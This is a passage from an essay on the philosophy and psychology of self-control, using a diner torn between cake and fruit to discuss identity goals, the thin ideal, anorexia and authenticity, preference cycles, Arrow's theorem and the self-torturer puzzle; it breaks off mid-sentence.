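O'Leary, Uusberg and Gross (2017), in *Identity and Self-Control*, explain that the value of each option builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until one option reaches a threshold and the person acts. Because of these fluctuations, identity makes her more likely to pick the fruit but doesn't guarantee it. The model needs no separate faculty of willpower, because "self-control" is just a name for decisions in which the person chooses the option that serves a long-term goal.

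O'Leary and colleagues also describe a different mechanism, in which a goal such as being a healthy person may strengthen the lower-level goal of eating healthily and weaken the goal of enjoying taste. That would raise w instead of adding a term. To test which happens, we could offer Nora two desserts that taste the same and are equally good for her figure, only one of which she thinks a healthy eater would order. The extra term would make her prefer that dessert, but a higher w would not.

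An identity goal could make Nora's choices more stable, but only if m stays fairly constant. Oyserman (2017), in *An identity based motivation framework for self regulation*, calls the stability of identity a "useful illusion". If Nora's view of herself depends on where she is, m will change just as w did. In *The Identity-Value Model of Self-Regulation*, a reply to such comments, Berkman and colleagues accept that social identities change with context, but maintain that core values are stable because they are abstract. They add that people tend to be in similar situations over time, often by choice. That would keep Nora's choices stable only while her surroundings stayed much the same.

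Plenty of evidence links identity and eating. *You Are What You Eat… But Do You Eat What You Are?*, a research review, found a significant link in every study that tested for a direct one. It also reports improvements in 15 studies that tried to strengthen an identity or bring it to mind. This agreement may partly reflect which studies get published, and the links can be modest. In *Associations of Eating Identities With Self-Reported Dietary Behaviors and Body Mass Index*, the correlation between seeing oneself as a healthy eater and reporting eating more fruit and vegetables was 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation between people. People may also see themselves as healthy eaters because they already eat a lot of fruit.

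Kettle, Loveland and Häubl (2013), in *Do Restrained Eaters Identify as Dieters?*, found that restrained eaters ate more after signing their names, which brings the self to mind. This result at first seems to conflict with the model. The researchers think that signing suppressed these people's habitual thoughts about dieting. If so, someone can try to control her weight for years without thinking of herself as a dieter.

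### Choices as evidence about oneself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole offer another explanation of why one slice can matter so much. In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), they assume that people are unsure how much willpower they have, and later remember what they did better than how they felt at the time. A person therefore learns about her character from her choices. If Nora gives in tonight, she may conclude that she is weak and see less point in resisting tomorrow. In a 2011 paper, Bénabou and Tirole extend this to what people believe about their values, and add that people may also care about these beliefs for their own sake.

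For a simple example, suppose Nora thinks she is equally likely to be disciplined or undisciplined. A disciplined person would choose fruit 80% of the time, and an undisciplined one 40% of the time. The probability that she is disciplined is then:

- after choosing fruit, 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3
- after choosing cake, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4

The difference is 5/12, so if being certain that she was disciplined would be worth 6 points to her, choosing fruit is worth an extra 2.5 points. With w at 1, the cake would otherwise lead by 1 point, so she now chooses the fruit.

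If the café had run out of cake, both kinds of person would eat fruit, and Nora would learn nothing about herself. Commitment can therefore make her worse off, because it takes away the chance to prove to herself which kind she is. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, by contrast, removing a cake that she would have resisted never makes her worse off.

The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky tested a similar idea in 1984. Students held an arm in very cold water, exercised, and then put the arm in the water again. Some had been told that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and others that they tolerate it for less time. On average, the students changed how long they lasted in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, although this couldn't affect their hearts. Most denied doing so on purpose. This supports the idea that people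 choose actions for what those actions indicate about them, though in this study they indicated health rather than character.

Thinking well of oneself can also weaken restraint. In 2005 Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar led some dieters to feel that they had made good progress. 85% of these dieters chose a chocolate bar over an apple as a parting gift, compared with 58% of those who felt they had made less progress. So choosing fruit may help Nora resist again if she sees it as proof of her commitment, but it may give her an excuse to eat cake if she sees it as progress.

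Bénabou and Tirole also recognise that fear of setting a bad precedent can make people's rules too rigid, and they give anorexia as one example of the compulsive behaviour that may result. A person can keep obeying a rule long after it has stopped serving its purpose, because of what breaking it would show about her.

### Aspiring to a value

Sometimes a person doesn't yet have the values that she wants to live by. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student can't fully explain what is good about the music, because she hasn't learnt to hear it. She may need the prospect of a good grade or a treat to keep listening. Callard argues that she can still be acting rationally, since she knows that her grasp of the music's value is incomplete and is trying to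 improve it.

Callard distinguishes aspiration from ambition, in which a person already understands the value of what she is pursuing. If Nora knows exactly what she likes about being thin, her goal is an ambition. But if she hopes to enjoy simple food and suspects there is something in it she can't yet appreciate, she is an aspirant.

Callard supports her account mainly with arguments and examples. The coffee experiment by DeMarree and colleagues fits it fairly well, because students who wished they liked coffee more asked for more sugar and creamer. They may have been using sweetness to help them acquire the taste, but they may also have wanted a nicer drink.

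According to Callard, an aspirant judges her efforts by the standards of the person she is trying to become. This gives an identity goal some authority over present pleasure, but only if what she is learning to appreciate has value. People can also learn to love bad things, so if Nora later approves of the change, that alone doesn't show she was right to make it.

### Absorbing the thin ideal

Nora probably did not come to value thinness on her own. *Evidence for a specific distortion in perceptual body image in eating disorders* describes the tripartite influence model, the main account of how people absorb the thin ideal. In this model, family, peers and the media pressure people to be thin, and some people internalise the ideal, so that being thin becomes important to them. They then tend to be dissatisfied with their bodies, because most people don't match the ideal.

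In *Examining body appreciation in six countries*, a survey of about 1,100 people, those who had internalised the thin ideal more strongly appreciated their bodies less, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation with perceived media pressure was stronger, at −0.49, but people who already dislike their bodies may notice more pressure. Experiments avoid this problem. In a meta-analysis of experiments summarised in *#ForYou?*, people felt worse about their bodies after seeing pictures of thin models than after seeing larger models or objects. This is a short-term effect on how people feel, and doesn't show that they acquire a lasting ideal.

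Anne Becker and colleagues surveyed schoolgirls in Fiji in 1995, just after television arrived in the area, and again in 1998. The share with high scores on a questionnaire about disordered eating rose from 13% to 29%, and some girls said they wanted to look like television characters. However, the two surveys covered different groups of about 60 girls each, and other things in Fiji may have changed too.

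Wanting to be thin can also mean wanting to escape contempt. In *The Unique Associations of Thin‐Ideal Internalization and Internalized Weight Stigma*, Harris, Hahn and Forney (2025) distinguish between absorbing the thin ideal and absorbing society's low opinion of fat people. In the second case, a concern about other people's reactions has become part of how a person judges herself.

Nora's having absorbed her goal doesn't by itself show that it isn't really hers, since she may also have learnt to love cake from birthday parties and advertising. A better question is whether she would keep the goal if she understood where it came from and thought critically about it. Eric Stice and colleagues developed a programme in which young women argue against the thin ideal in discussions and writing, and in randomised trials the women came to endorse it less. This is weaker evidence against the ideal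 than it seems, because people tend to persuade themselves of whatever they argue for, so the same women might have become more attached to thinness if asked to defend it.

### Anorexia and the real self

Anorexia nervosa is a serious and sometimes fatal illness in which people severely restrict what they eat and intensely fear gaining weight. It is very different from Nora's ordinary wish to be thin, but it is relevant to how much authority identity goals should have, because people with anorexia can value thinness for years and feel that being thin is part of who they are.

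*Anorexia nervosa and the language of authenticity* (2011), by Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and two colleagues, draws on interviews with 29 women receiving treatment in the south of England. Many of the women wondered whether the illness was part of their real selves. One 36-year-old described her anorexia as another half of her, in constant battle with "the real me". Another woman, quoted in *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy*, said she had not really wanted treatment, but a little voice deep down told her she did.

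Other patients find it harder to separate themselves from the illness. In earlier interviews by Tan, Hope and Anne Stewart, published in 2003, one young woman said that everything would be different if her anorexia disappeared, including her personality. *First, do no harm* describes thoughts that come from anorexia as ego-syntonic, meaning they feel like one's own. But patients can feel that the illness is part of them without being content with it. According to *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry*, the women Hope and colleagues interviewed were struggling and not satisfied with anorexia as a "life choice".

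*Being and doing anorexia nervosa*, a first-person account, shows how strong the conflict can be. Its author desperately wanted to eat but could not allow herself to. In hospital, where meals were not negotiable, she enjoyed some aspects of eating and was grateful that she "had to" eat.

The interviews are limited evidence about whose values these are, because all 29 women were in treatment, where clinicians may encourage patients to think of the illness as separate from themselves. The Hastings Center's *Study of women with anorexia nervosa finds inner conflicts* (2011) quotes the researchers as saying that it remains to be tested whether patients who make this separation are more successful at recovering.

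Clinicians often distinguish between what a patient wants and what her illness makes her say. In *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% of respondents agreed that a patient's refusal of treatment is due to the illness and doesn't fully reflect her true wishes. Most (69%) thought that patients with mild anorexia were choosing their behaviour, but most (59%) thought that patients with severe anorexia were not. On the separate question of whether patients are able to make decisions, Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, found that only 23% of physicians in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US believed that patients with anorexia lack this capacity.

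Some writers argue that anorexia creates "pathological values" that undermine a person's autonomy. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the objection that this can be circular, because assessors may presume that a patient can't decide for herself simply because she has anorexia. To avoid this, they need evidence beyond the diagnosis. For example, her view of food might change as she becomes better nourished, or her refusal to eat might get in the way of other things she cares about.

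Patients' later gratitude for treatment is another possible source of evidence, and *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists several papers that discuss it. This gratitude is some evidence, especially when a patient gives reasons that she would have recognised at the time. But treatment changes how people see things, so their later approval of it isn't fully independent evidence. Even if an illness has shaped a refusal, that doesn't settle whether doctors may override it, which also depends on how much danger the patient is in.

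### Against always siding with the long-term self

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that people can act rationally against their own considered judgement. In a 2000 paper she describes Emily, who has always believed that she should get a PhD in chemistry. Once she starts, Emily feels restless and sad, and eventually quits on impulse, thinking that she is being irrational. But she felt this way because the work didn't suit her, which was a good reason to quit and one she had overlooked when she deliberated. Similarly, someone who has resolved to refuse every dessert might accept a slice of her grandmother's cake for the sake of a happy afternoon together, and mistake this for weakness.

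Such cases show that a considered judgement can be worse than an impulse, but not how often this happens, since Arpaly stipulates that Emily's reasons are good. Nora can't stipulate that her own reasons are good, and a craving may feel as reasonable to her as an insight.

Later regret doesn't always favour restraint either. In *Repenting Hyperopia* (hyperopia means long-sightedness), Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue that people regret having been too virtuous more as time passes, because guilt at indulging fades while the feeling of having missed out grows. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed*, students in one study thought they had relaxed too much in their most recent winter break but worked too much in the one a year earlier. In another study, described in Columbia Business School's *Let Them Eat Cake* (2007), people imagined having chosen chocolate cake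 over fruit salad. They mentioned guilt more often when they imagined looking back the next day than ten years later.

Hardly anyone remembers a slice of cake after ten years, so the dessert study probably reflects how people think about indulgence in general more than their memory of a particular dessert. People may also overlook the benefits of restraint, since they have no memory of an illness they avoided. In a working version of the paper, Keinan and Kivetz accept that people who suffer severe long-term harm from indulging, such as smokers who become gravely ill, are likely to regret it. Not everyone restrains themselves too much, either. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, found that aversion to indulgence varies from person to person and differs from high self-control.

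How regret changes with time is also somewhat uncertain. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a mixed result for a related finding, that people regret actions more at first and inaction more later. The replication found weaker effects than the original in three studies and no such pattern in another. Still, the regret studies give some reason not to assume that a person taking the longest view would always favour the fruit.

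Outsiders are biased judges of which want is really Nora's, since people tend to see someone's true self in whatever they themselves approve of. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe published experiments on this in 2014, and Lee and Feldman repeated two of them with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. Participants again thought that morally good changes reflected a person's true self more than bad ones did, although the effect was smaller than in the original. Liberals and conservatives also tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own politics, and this effect was much larger than in the original.

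Those studies were about morals and politics, so their findings may not fully apply to dessert. But *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses evidence that observers' moral views also affect whether they think someone has shown weakness of will. Two friends who saw Nora eat the cake might therefore disagree about whether it was a lapse.

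Philosophers may be biased about what counts as a person's real self. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses Knobe's example of Mark Pierpont, a Christian who disapproved of his own homosexual desires. Members of the public tended to identify his real self with his desires, while most philosophers have identified a person's real self with their commitments and values. Frankfurt's hierarchy of wants, which treats commitments as decisive, may therefore appeal more to people who already value reflection.

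### What gives a want authority

There are still good reasons to take long-term goals seriously. Severe damage to health is hard to undo and can prevent many later pleasures, whereas Nora can usually have cake another day. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed about 1,000 New Zealanders from birth to age 32 and reported in 2011 that children with more self-control tended to become healthier and better-off adults. The study can't prove that self-control was the cause, and it measured much more than how children dealt with food. It also supports caring about health, and that isn't always a reason to be thinner.

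Long-term goals also tend to be more stable, which lets a person plan around them. Nora may want to be thin at breakfast, at noon and the next morning, but crave cake for only an hour. But counting hours understates how much she wants cake, because people rarely think about the pleasure of food when there is none nearby. Endorsement after reflection is the strongest of these reasons, because it lets Nora take both wants into account. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, similarly argue that choosing pleasure is a failure of self-control only if the choice goes against a long-term goal and the person expects to regret it.

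Anorexia shows that a want doesn't gain authority just by lasting a long time or being central to someone's identity. Learning a want from others doesn't disqualify it, and an observer's sense of who the real Nora is proves little. Reflection is a better test, provided it goes beyond asking whether she approves of her goal. She should still endorse it when she is hungry as well as when she is full, when she knows where it came from and how it affects her health, and when she has taken full account of the pleasure she would lose. Her endorsement should not be the result of fear, illness or lack of food.

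She should also be willing to relax the goal if it starts to damage her health or the other things she cares about. Emily's case shows that a person's unhappiness can be evidence that her considered judgement is wrong. An aspirant can't fully pass the test of reflection yet, but she can treat her goal as provisional and watch whether she comes to see the value she hoped for.

Enjoying cake can pass these tests too. Omar might reflect on both his wants and keep both. Nora might keep her concern for her health and drop the wish to look like the women in magazines, which would lower w, but not to zero. But even if both wants have authority, that doesn't settle how many points of taste a point of figure is worth.

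## Why the two wants may not give one ranking

Suppose it is eight in the evening, Nora is moderately hungry, and nothing about her changes while she reads the menu. She may still have no preference between some of the dishes, or she may prefer one dish to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

### Cake and fruit unranked

If Nora ranks one dessert above another only when both her wants agree, she can't rank cake against fruit. Philosophers often call values that conflict in this way incommensurable, but the word has several meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two that James Griffin distinguished. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of the first is worth more than any amount of the second. There is a discontinuity if *enough* of the first outranks any amount of the second. For example, Nora might give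 up a little health for a cake, but not her basic health for any number of cakes.

Neither of these leaves any desserts unranked. If figure trumped taste, Nora would rank every dessert by figure and use taste only to break ties. She could even number the desserts on a café menu in order of preference. She could not number them all if taste and figure varied continuously. At each level of figure, she would have to give tastier desserts higher numbers, so each level would take up its own stretch of the number line. Each stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there would be more levels of figure than there are fractions.

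Gustafsson tests for a real gap by making one option slightly worse. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, makes one slightly better instead. Suppose Nora prefers a cake with a few raspberries to the plain cake, but still doesn't prefer the raspberry cake to the fruit. Then the plain cake and the fruit are not equally good.

Many philosophers would conclude that the two can't be compared. Chang thinks they can, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her chaining argument starts from a clear case, in which the fruit is better than a stale, tasteless cake. That cake could be improved in tiny steps, in taste alone, until it is as good as the café's. Chang assumes that such a small change in one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the fruit and the café's cake must be comparable too. *Parity and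 Comparability* raises the concern that this assumption may beg the question, because someone who believes in incomparability will expect it to begin somewhere along the chain.

Whichever side is right, a *set* of utility functions can describe a ranking with gaps. The rule is:

Nora prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X the higher number.

Suppose she thinks any weight on figure from 1 to 2 is reasonable. Each weight gives one function, and the two extremes are enough to check:

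| | Value at w = 1 | Value at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 6 | 6 |
| Cake with raspberries | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Fruit | 5 | 8 |
| Sundae | 4 | 1 |

Every function ranks the sundae last and the cake with raspberries above the plain cake. Some functions rank the fruit above each cake and others rank it below, so she doesn't rank it against either cake. A cake would need a taste score above 8 to beat the fruit at every weight. If she allowed every weight from zero upwards, even the sundae would be unranked against the others, because it is the tastiest.

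The set doesn't explain why she has a range of weights. She may have one exact weight and not know it yet, in which case more thought should narrow the range. Or her weight may be vague, like the number of hairs that makes a man bald, and then more thought won't narrow the range.

Gaps in her ranking can also leave her worse off. If she has the cake with raspberries, she might swap it for the fruit, and then swap the fruit for the plain cake. She never accepts anything she ranks below what she has, but she ends up with a worse cake than she started with. She can avoid this by refusing anything she ranks below an option she has already given up. But then whether she will swap the fruit for the plain cake depends on how she got the fruit.

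### Three criteria and a circle

Now Nora is choosing a whole meal, and she also cares about the price. The cake is a small slice and the pasta a large bowl, so her three criteria rank them like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | cake | pasta | salad |
| Figure | salad | cake | pasta |
| Cost | pasta | salad | cake |

Suppose a person compares dishes two at a time on taste, cost and the effect on her figure, and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three. Cake beats pasta on taste and figure, pasta beats salad on taste and cost, and salad beats cake on figure and cost. So she prefers cake to pasta, pasta to salad and salad to cake, even though each criterion on its own gives a consistent ranking.

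The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that it also occurs within one person who judges by several criteria. Moscati (2004) reports in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* that May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was the most intelligent, the second the most beautiful and the third the richest. As with Nora's dishes, the first beat the second on two of the three criteria, the second beat the third on two, and the third beat the first on two. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first.

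Chance could explain the number of cycles, since about 15 of the 62 students would have made one if they had all chosen by tossing coins. But chance would produce cycles in each direction about equally often, and these 17 all went in the direction that majority rule predicts.

The cycles could also have arisen without students weighing the three criteria together. Suppose a student judged each pair by a single criterion, chosen at random each time. She would make the predicted choice two times in three, and so complete the predicted cycle with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 18 cycles in that direction and two in the other, which is close to what May found. These students would have used a consistent ranking for each question but changed rankings between questions.

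Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, press this point against the whole literature on cycles. If Nora goes by taste on a third of evenings, by figure on a third and by cost on the rest, she will choose cake over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over cake two thirds of the time each. Added up, her choices look cyclical, but on any one evening she has a ranking. They show that changing between rankings can't produce just any pattern. If P(x,y) is how often a person chooses x over y, her choices must satisfy:

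P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1

Nora's choices just meet this limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits, and four did so significantly, which is no more than would be expected by chance. But pooling can hide one person's cycle if other participants' choices balance it out, so the data are compatible with everyone having a ranking but don't show that everyone did.

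Careless answers can also produce cycles. Moscati describes a 1957 study in which the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students compare the seriousness of 13 crimes, then do so again two months later. Over 90% of the cycles in the first round did not recur in the second. Rose thought most of the cycles were slips, and that the rest arose because students had to choose between crimes they found equally serious. May's students could not declare a tie either. But Rose asked about only one criterion, seriousness, so his students had less reason than May's to give cyclic answers.

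### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Nora might hope that a cleverer rule than majority would always turn her three rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that hardly any rule can. He was writing about voters, but the mathematics is the same if we replace the voters with criteria. Suppose there are at least three dishes, and Nora wants a rule that does the following:

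- It gives her a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the rankings by taste, figure and cost happen to be.
- If all the criteria favour one dish over another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of any two dishes depends only on how the criteria order those two (independence).

Arrow proved that any rule that meets all these conditions gives one criterion priority over all the others. If one dish ranks above another on that criterion, it also ranks higher overall, even if the order is reversed on every other criterion.

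Suppose that when Nora ranks the dishes on her menu, taste and figure together always outweigh cost. Both favour cake over pasta, so she ranks cake above pasta. If she ranks salad below cake, she is following taste alone on that pair, against figure and cost. If she ranks salad level with cake or higher, salad is also above pasta, and she is following figure alone on salad and pasta, against taste and cost.

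Say it was taste. By independence, taste must always settle cake against salad when the other two criteria disagree with it. Now imagine a menu on which all three criteria favour salad over pasta, while only taste favours cake over salad. Cake goes above salad and salad above pasta, so cake must go above pasta, even if figure and cost both favour pasta over cake. Taste now settles that pair too, and similar steps extend this to every pair. (The full proof covers the other starting points in much the same way.)

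A person can choose by one criterion alone, as those who compared holidays only by price did. But then her other wants matter only when that criterion leaves a tie.

Under Arrow's conditions, she can use only the order of the dishes on each criterion, not how far apart they are. Suppose that cake, pasta and salad score 6, 4 and 3 for taste, 0, −1 and 3 for figure, and −2, 0 and −1 for cost. The three rankings are the same as before, but the totals are 4, 3 and 5, so salad comes first, then cake, then pasta. Pasta still beats salad on taste and cost, but by only one point each, and it loses by four points on figure.

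Totals can't form a cycle, but they depend on the units. If we double the taste scores, the totals become 10, 7 and 8, and cake comes first. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each want separately does not avoid Arrow's result. Nora must also be able to say how a difference in taste compares with a difference in figure, which she can't do if she has a gap between the two.

### Small differences

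Two criteria can't produce a majority cycle, because they either agree or split one against one. But taste and figure can produce a cycle if Nora ignores small differences in one of them, as the coffee drinker did with her lumps of sugar. Suppose a café sells slices in three sizes:

| Slice | Taste | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 3.5 | −1 |
| Large | 5 | −2 |

If two options differ by more than one point in how good they are for her figure, she chooses the one that is better for it. Otherwise, she chooses the one that tastes better. She therefore prefers large to medium and medium to small, but small to large.

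Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied this kind of rule. His example was an employer who picks the more intelligent of two applicants, but goes by experience if their IQs differ by three points or less, because so small a difference is unreliable. He also showed that a person can end up in a cycle without ignoring small differences, if she compares options feature by feature and gives large differences more than proportional weight. Say a figure difference of 1 counts as 1, but a difference of 2 counts as 4, while taste differences count at face value. Moving up one size gains 1.5 for taste and loses 1 for figure, so she prefers the larger size, but moving up two sizes gains 3 and loses 4, so she prefers the smaller one, which produces the same cycle as before. Tversky proved that with three or more features, such comparisons are sure to be transitive only if every difference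 counts in proportion to its size, which makes them equivalent to adding up a separate score for each option.

In Tversky's main experiment, students chose between gambles that paid from $4.00 to $5.00. The higher the prize, the lower the chance of winning it, which students saw only as the black part of a disc. He expected people to go by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, whose chances were nearly equal, but to consider the chances when the gambles were far apart. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he invited back the eight who seemed to behave this way and showed each of them every pair 20 times over five weeks. One chose the higher prize between 75% and 85% of the time for neighbouring gambles, but only 15% of the time for the two extremes. Six of the eight showed cycles of this sort. In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants, and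 some emphatically denied that their choices could be intransitive and asked to see the record.

Tversky picked people who were likely to show cycles, so his results don't tell us how common cycles are. His statistics also overstated the evidence for them. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that only one student's violation was statistically significant. More recent work suggests that a minority of people do have cyclical preferences. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people each choice 60 times over 30 sessions, which let him estimate random errors separately from preferences. Seven were intransitive at least part of the time. He used gambles designed to bring out cycles, so the share could well be lower for everyday choices.

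### One more bite

*The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), describes a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric shock, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He receives $10,000 each time he turns it up by one, and can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he prefers each one to the one before. But at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would return all $10 million to be back at 0.

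Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like the self-torturer "in one way or another". Quinn's first example was people who like to eat but care about their appearance. One more bite gives them pleasure without visibly changing how they look, but many bites together do change it.

One reply is that some single bite must make a difference, since the total harm is the sum of the harm each bite adds. Suppose each of 100 bites gives Nora 1 unit of pleasure, and eating all 100 does 150 units of harm. The average bite then does more harm than good, so at least one isn't worth eating. If n bites do 0.015 × n² units of harm, the 33rd bite adds 0.975 units and the 34th adds 1.005, so she should stop after 33. If she eats more than 66, she will be worse off than if she had eaten none.

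The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy gave a subtler version of this reply. The self-torturer could try the settings in random order and record how often he calls each one "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". He will describe the bottom and top settings differently, so the frequencies must change somewhere between two neighbouring settings, perhaps from 3.7% "moderately painful" to 4%. He then has evidence that the higher setting hurts more on average, even though he can't feel the difference on any one occasion.

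Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, are not persuaded, because the man may care only about how he feels now, and how he would describe the settings on other occasions doesn't make them feel different now. This answer is weaker for food, because someone who cares about her health cares about what is happening in her body, whether or not she can notice it.

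The smoking example is harder to dismiss. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. Then there is no particular cigarette at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure, because a smoker with stable preferences faces the same choice every time. The standard theory seems to imply that she should either smoke every cigarette or never smoke at all. But it seems perfectly rational to smoke a few and then give up.

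They also point out that a choice can be reasonable on its own and unreasonable as part of a series. A man called Barry has back pain as severe as the pain at the setting where he would have had to stop. Someone offers him $100,000 for a single injection, never to be repeated, that will worsen the pain imperceptibly. Surely it is reasonable for him to accept. Similarly, Nora may have eaten as much cake this month as she thinks wise and still reasonably accept a slice at a friend's wedding. If one particular step in a series were a bad bargain in itself, the same trade should also be a bad bargain when offered alone.

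Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion and no single action that decides whether they succeed. Writing a book is one, since a writer could always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but she won't finish it if she always does. Buying milk on the way home is not a vague project, because someone who has passed six of the seven shops on her route has to stop at the last one. Staying thin is a vague project, because no single serving of food decides whether a person succeeds.

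On their view, a person with such a project must do enough for it over time, and may act for it at a given moment even when she would prefer something else. Nora may therefore refuse tonight's cake even though eating it would make no real difference. If she never refuses, she has been irrational over the year, though not on any particular evening.

In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson replies that this can't justify revising the standard theory if vague projects only produce versions of the sorites, the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet if you keep removing grains, eventually no heap is left. Everyone has to solve this puzzle about vague words, whatever they think about rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer is a sorites case. Elson argues that their argument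 fails even for the self-torturer, and doesn't extend to most vague projects.

MacIntosh (2010) argues instead, in *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination*, that choosing from intransitive preferences isn't irrational, even if a person later regrets where it led. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that the self-torturer has a view about the whole series as well as about each step. If he were asked to pick one setting from the whole series, he would never pick the last. This seems right, and it applies to food too. Nora may want each further bite, but she wouldn't choose to eat a hundred.

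Tenenbaum and Raffman explain how many innocent evenings can add up to a failure, but they give Nora little guidance about tonight, because their view permits her either to eat the cake or to refuse it. Quinn's more definite advice was that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, because if he correctly foresaw his later preferences when he made the plan, it still binds him when he has them. White (2017) also considers this approach. It is weakest when the man reaches the stopping point, because he still prefers one more step and nothing forces him to keep to the plan.

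### Personal rules

Ainslie proposed that a person might keep to such a plan by following a personal rule, under which she treats today's choice as a precedent for all similar choices to come. She then compares eating a whole series of cakes with refusing them all.

Suppose Nora faces the choice every day, with the same hyperbolic values as in the Saturday dinner. If today is day 0, she now values the cake on day n at 6 / (1 + n) and abstaining that day at 10 / (3 + n).

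| Daily choices decided together | All cakes | All refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.29 |
| 17 | 20.64 | 20.48 |
| 18 | 20.97 | 20.98 |
| 30 | 23.97 | 25.58 |

Cake is ahead of abstaining by 2.67 today and by 0.5 tomorrow, and the two are equal on day 2. Abstaining is slightly ahead on every later day, and by the eighteenth choice these small leads add up to more than cake's lead on the first two days. Someone who discounts exponentially would gain nothing from a rule covering the whole series, because she prefers the same option every day.

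There is some evidence that grouping choices has this effect. In 2001 Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found that students were more willing to wait for larger amounts of money or pizza when one choice settled a whole series. Ainslie and John Monterosso reported a similar effect in rats in 2003. But in those experiments the first choice fixed the later ones, whereas Nora can eat cake today and still start her rule tomorrow, which by her present values is better than starting now.

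Bratman objected to Ainslie's account, arguing that if refusing tonight doesn't cause her to refuse on later nights, it is irrational to refuse for the sake of those later refusals. Ainslie's answer depends on her not knowing what she will do in future. If she makes an exception tonight, she has reason to expect more, and that expectation weakens her motive to refuse tomorrow. In that case tonight's choice does affect later ones, much as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, where people learn about their own willpower from what they do.

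This also explains why people like rules with sharp boundaries. Nora knows exactly when she has broken a rule like "no dessert on weekdays", even though the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. If her rule is only "not too much dessert", she has the self-torturer's problem again, because she can decide every evening that this one doesn't count and can't tell which evening sets the precedent.

Rules have drawbacks, several of which Ainslie discussed at length. One, which Bénabou and Tirole also noted, is rigidity. If Nora fears setting a precedent, she may refuse a slice at her grandmother's birthday that she might have accepted had she weighed both wants calmly. She can write exceptions, such as birthdays, into the rule beforehand. Exceptions she invents at the table are riskier, since she can find some reason to call most evenings special.

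The rule can also fail because she believes it has failed. Suppose she eats one slice and concludes that she will probably eat cake every evening from now on. She would then no longer expect refusing tomorrow to make her refuse on later evenings, so she is back in the first row of the table, where cake scores higher, 6 to 3.33.

Something like this may happen to dieters. In 1975 Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some students milkshakes and then asked them to taste ice cream. Most people ate less ice cream after a milkshake, but those who habitually restrained their eating ate more, as if there were no longer any point in holding back. The study was small, and it didn't show what the students were thinking. A person who expects occasional lapses and doesn't treat one as proof of anything is less likely to react this way. But this more forgiving rule also gives her less reason to refuse the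 cake tonight, because she has less to fear from a lapse.

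## Inferring what a person wants from what they eat

Someone at the next table can see what Nora orders, but not her cravings or personal rules. Economists' standard method for inferring wants from choices is revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If Nora could have had the fruit but takes the cake, they infer that she prefers the cake. The method doesn't rely on people describing their wants accurately, and choices are often easier to record than opinions.

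It is harder to apply when a person departs from her own plan. Suppose Nora says on Monday that she will skip Saturday's cake, and on Saturday she eats it. An onlooker could explain this lapse in at least three ways:

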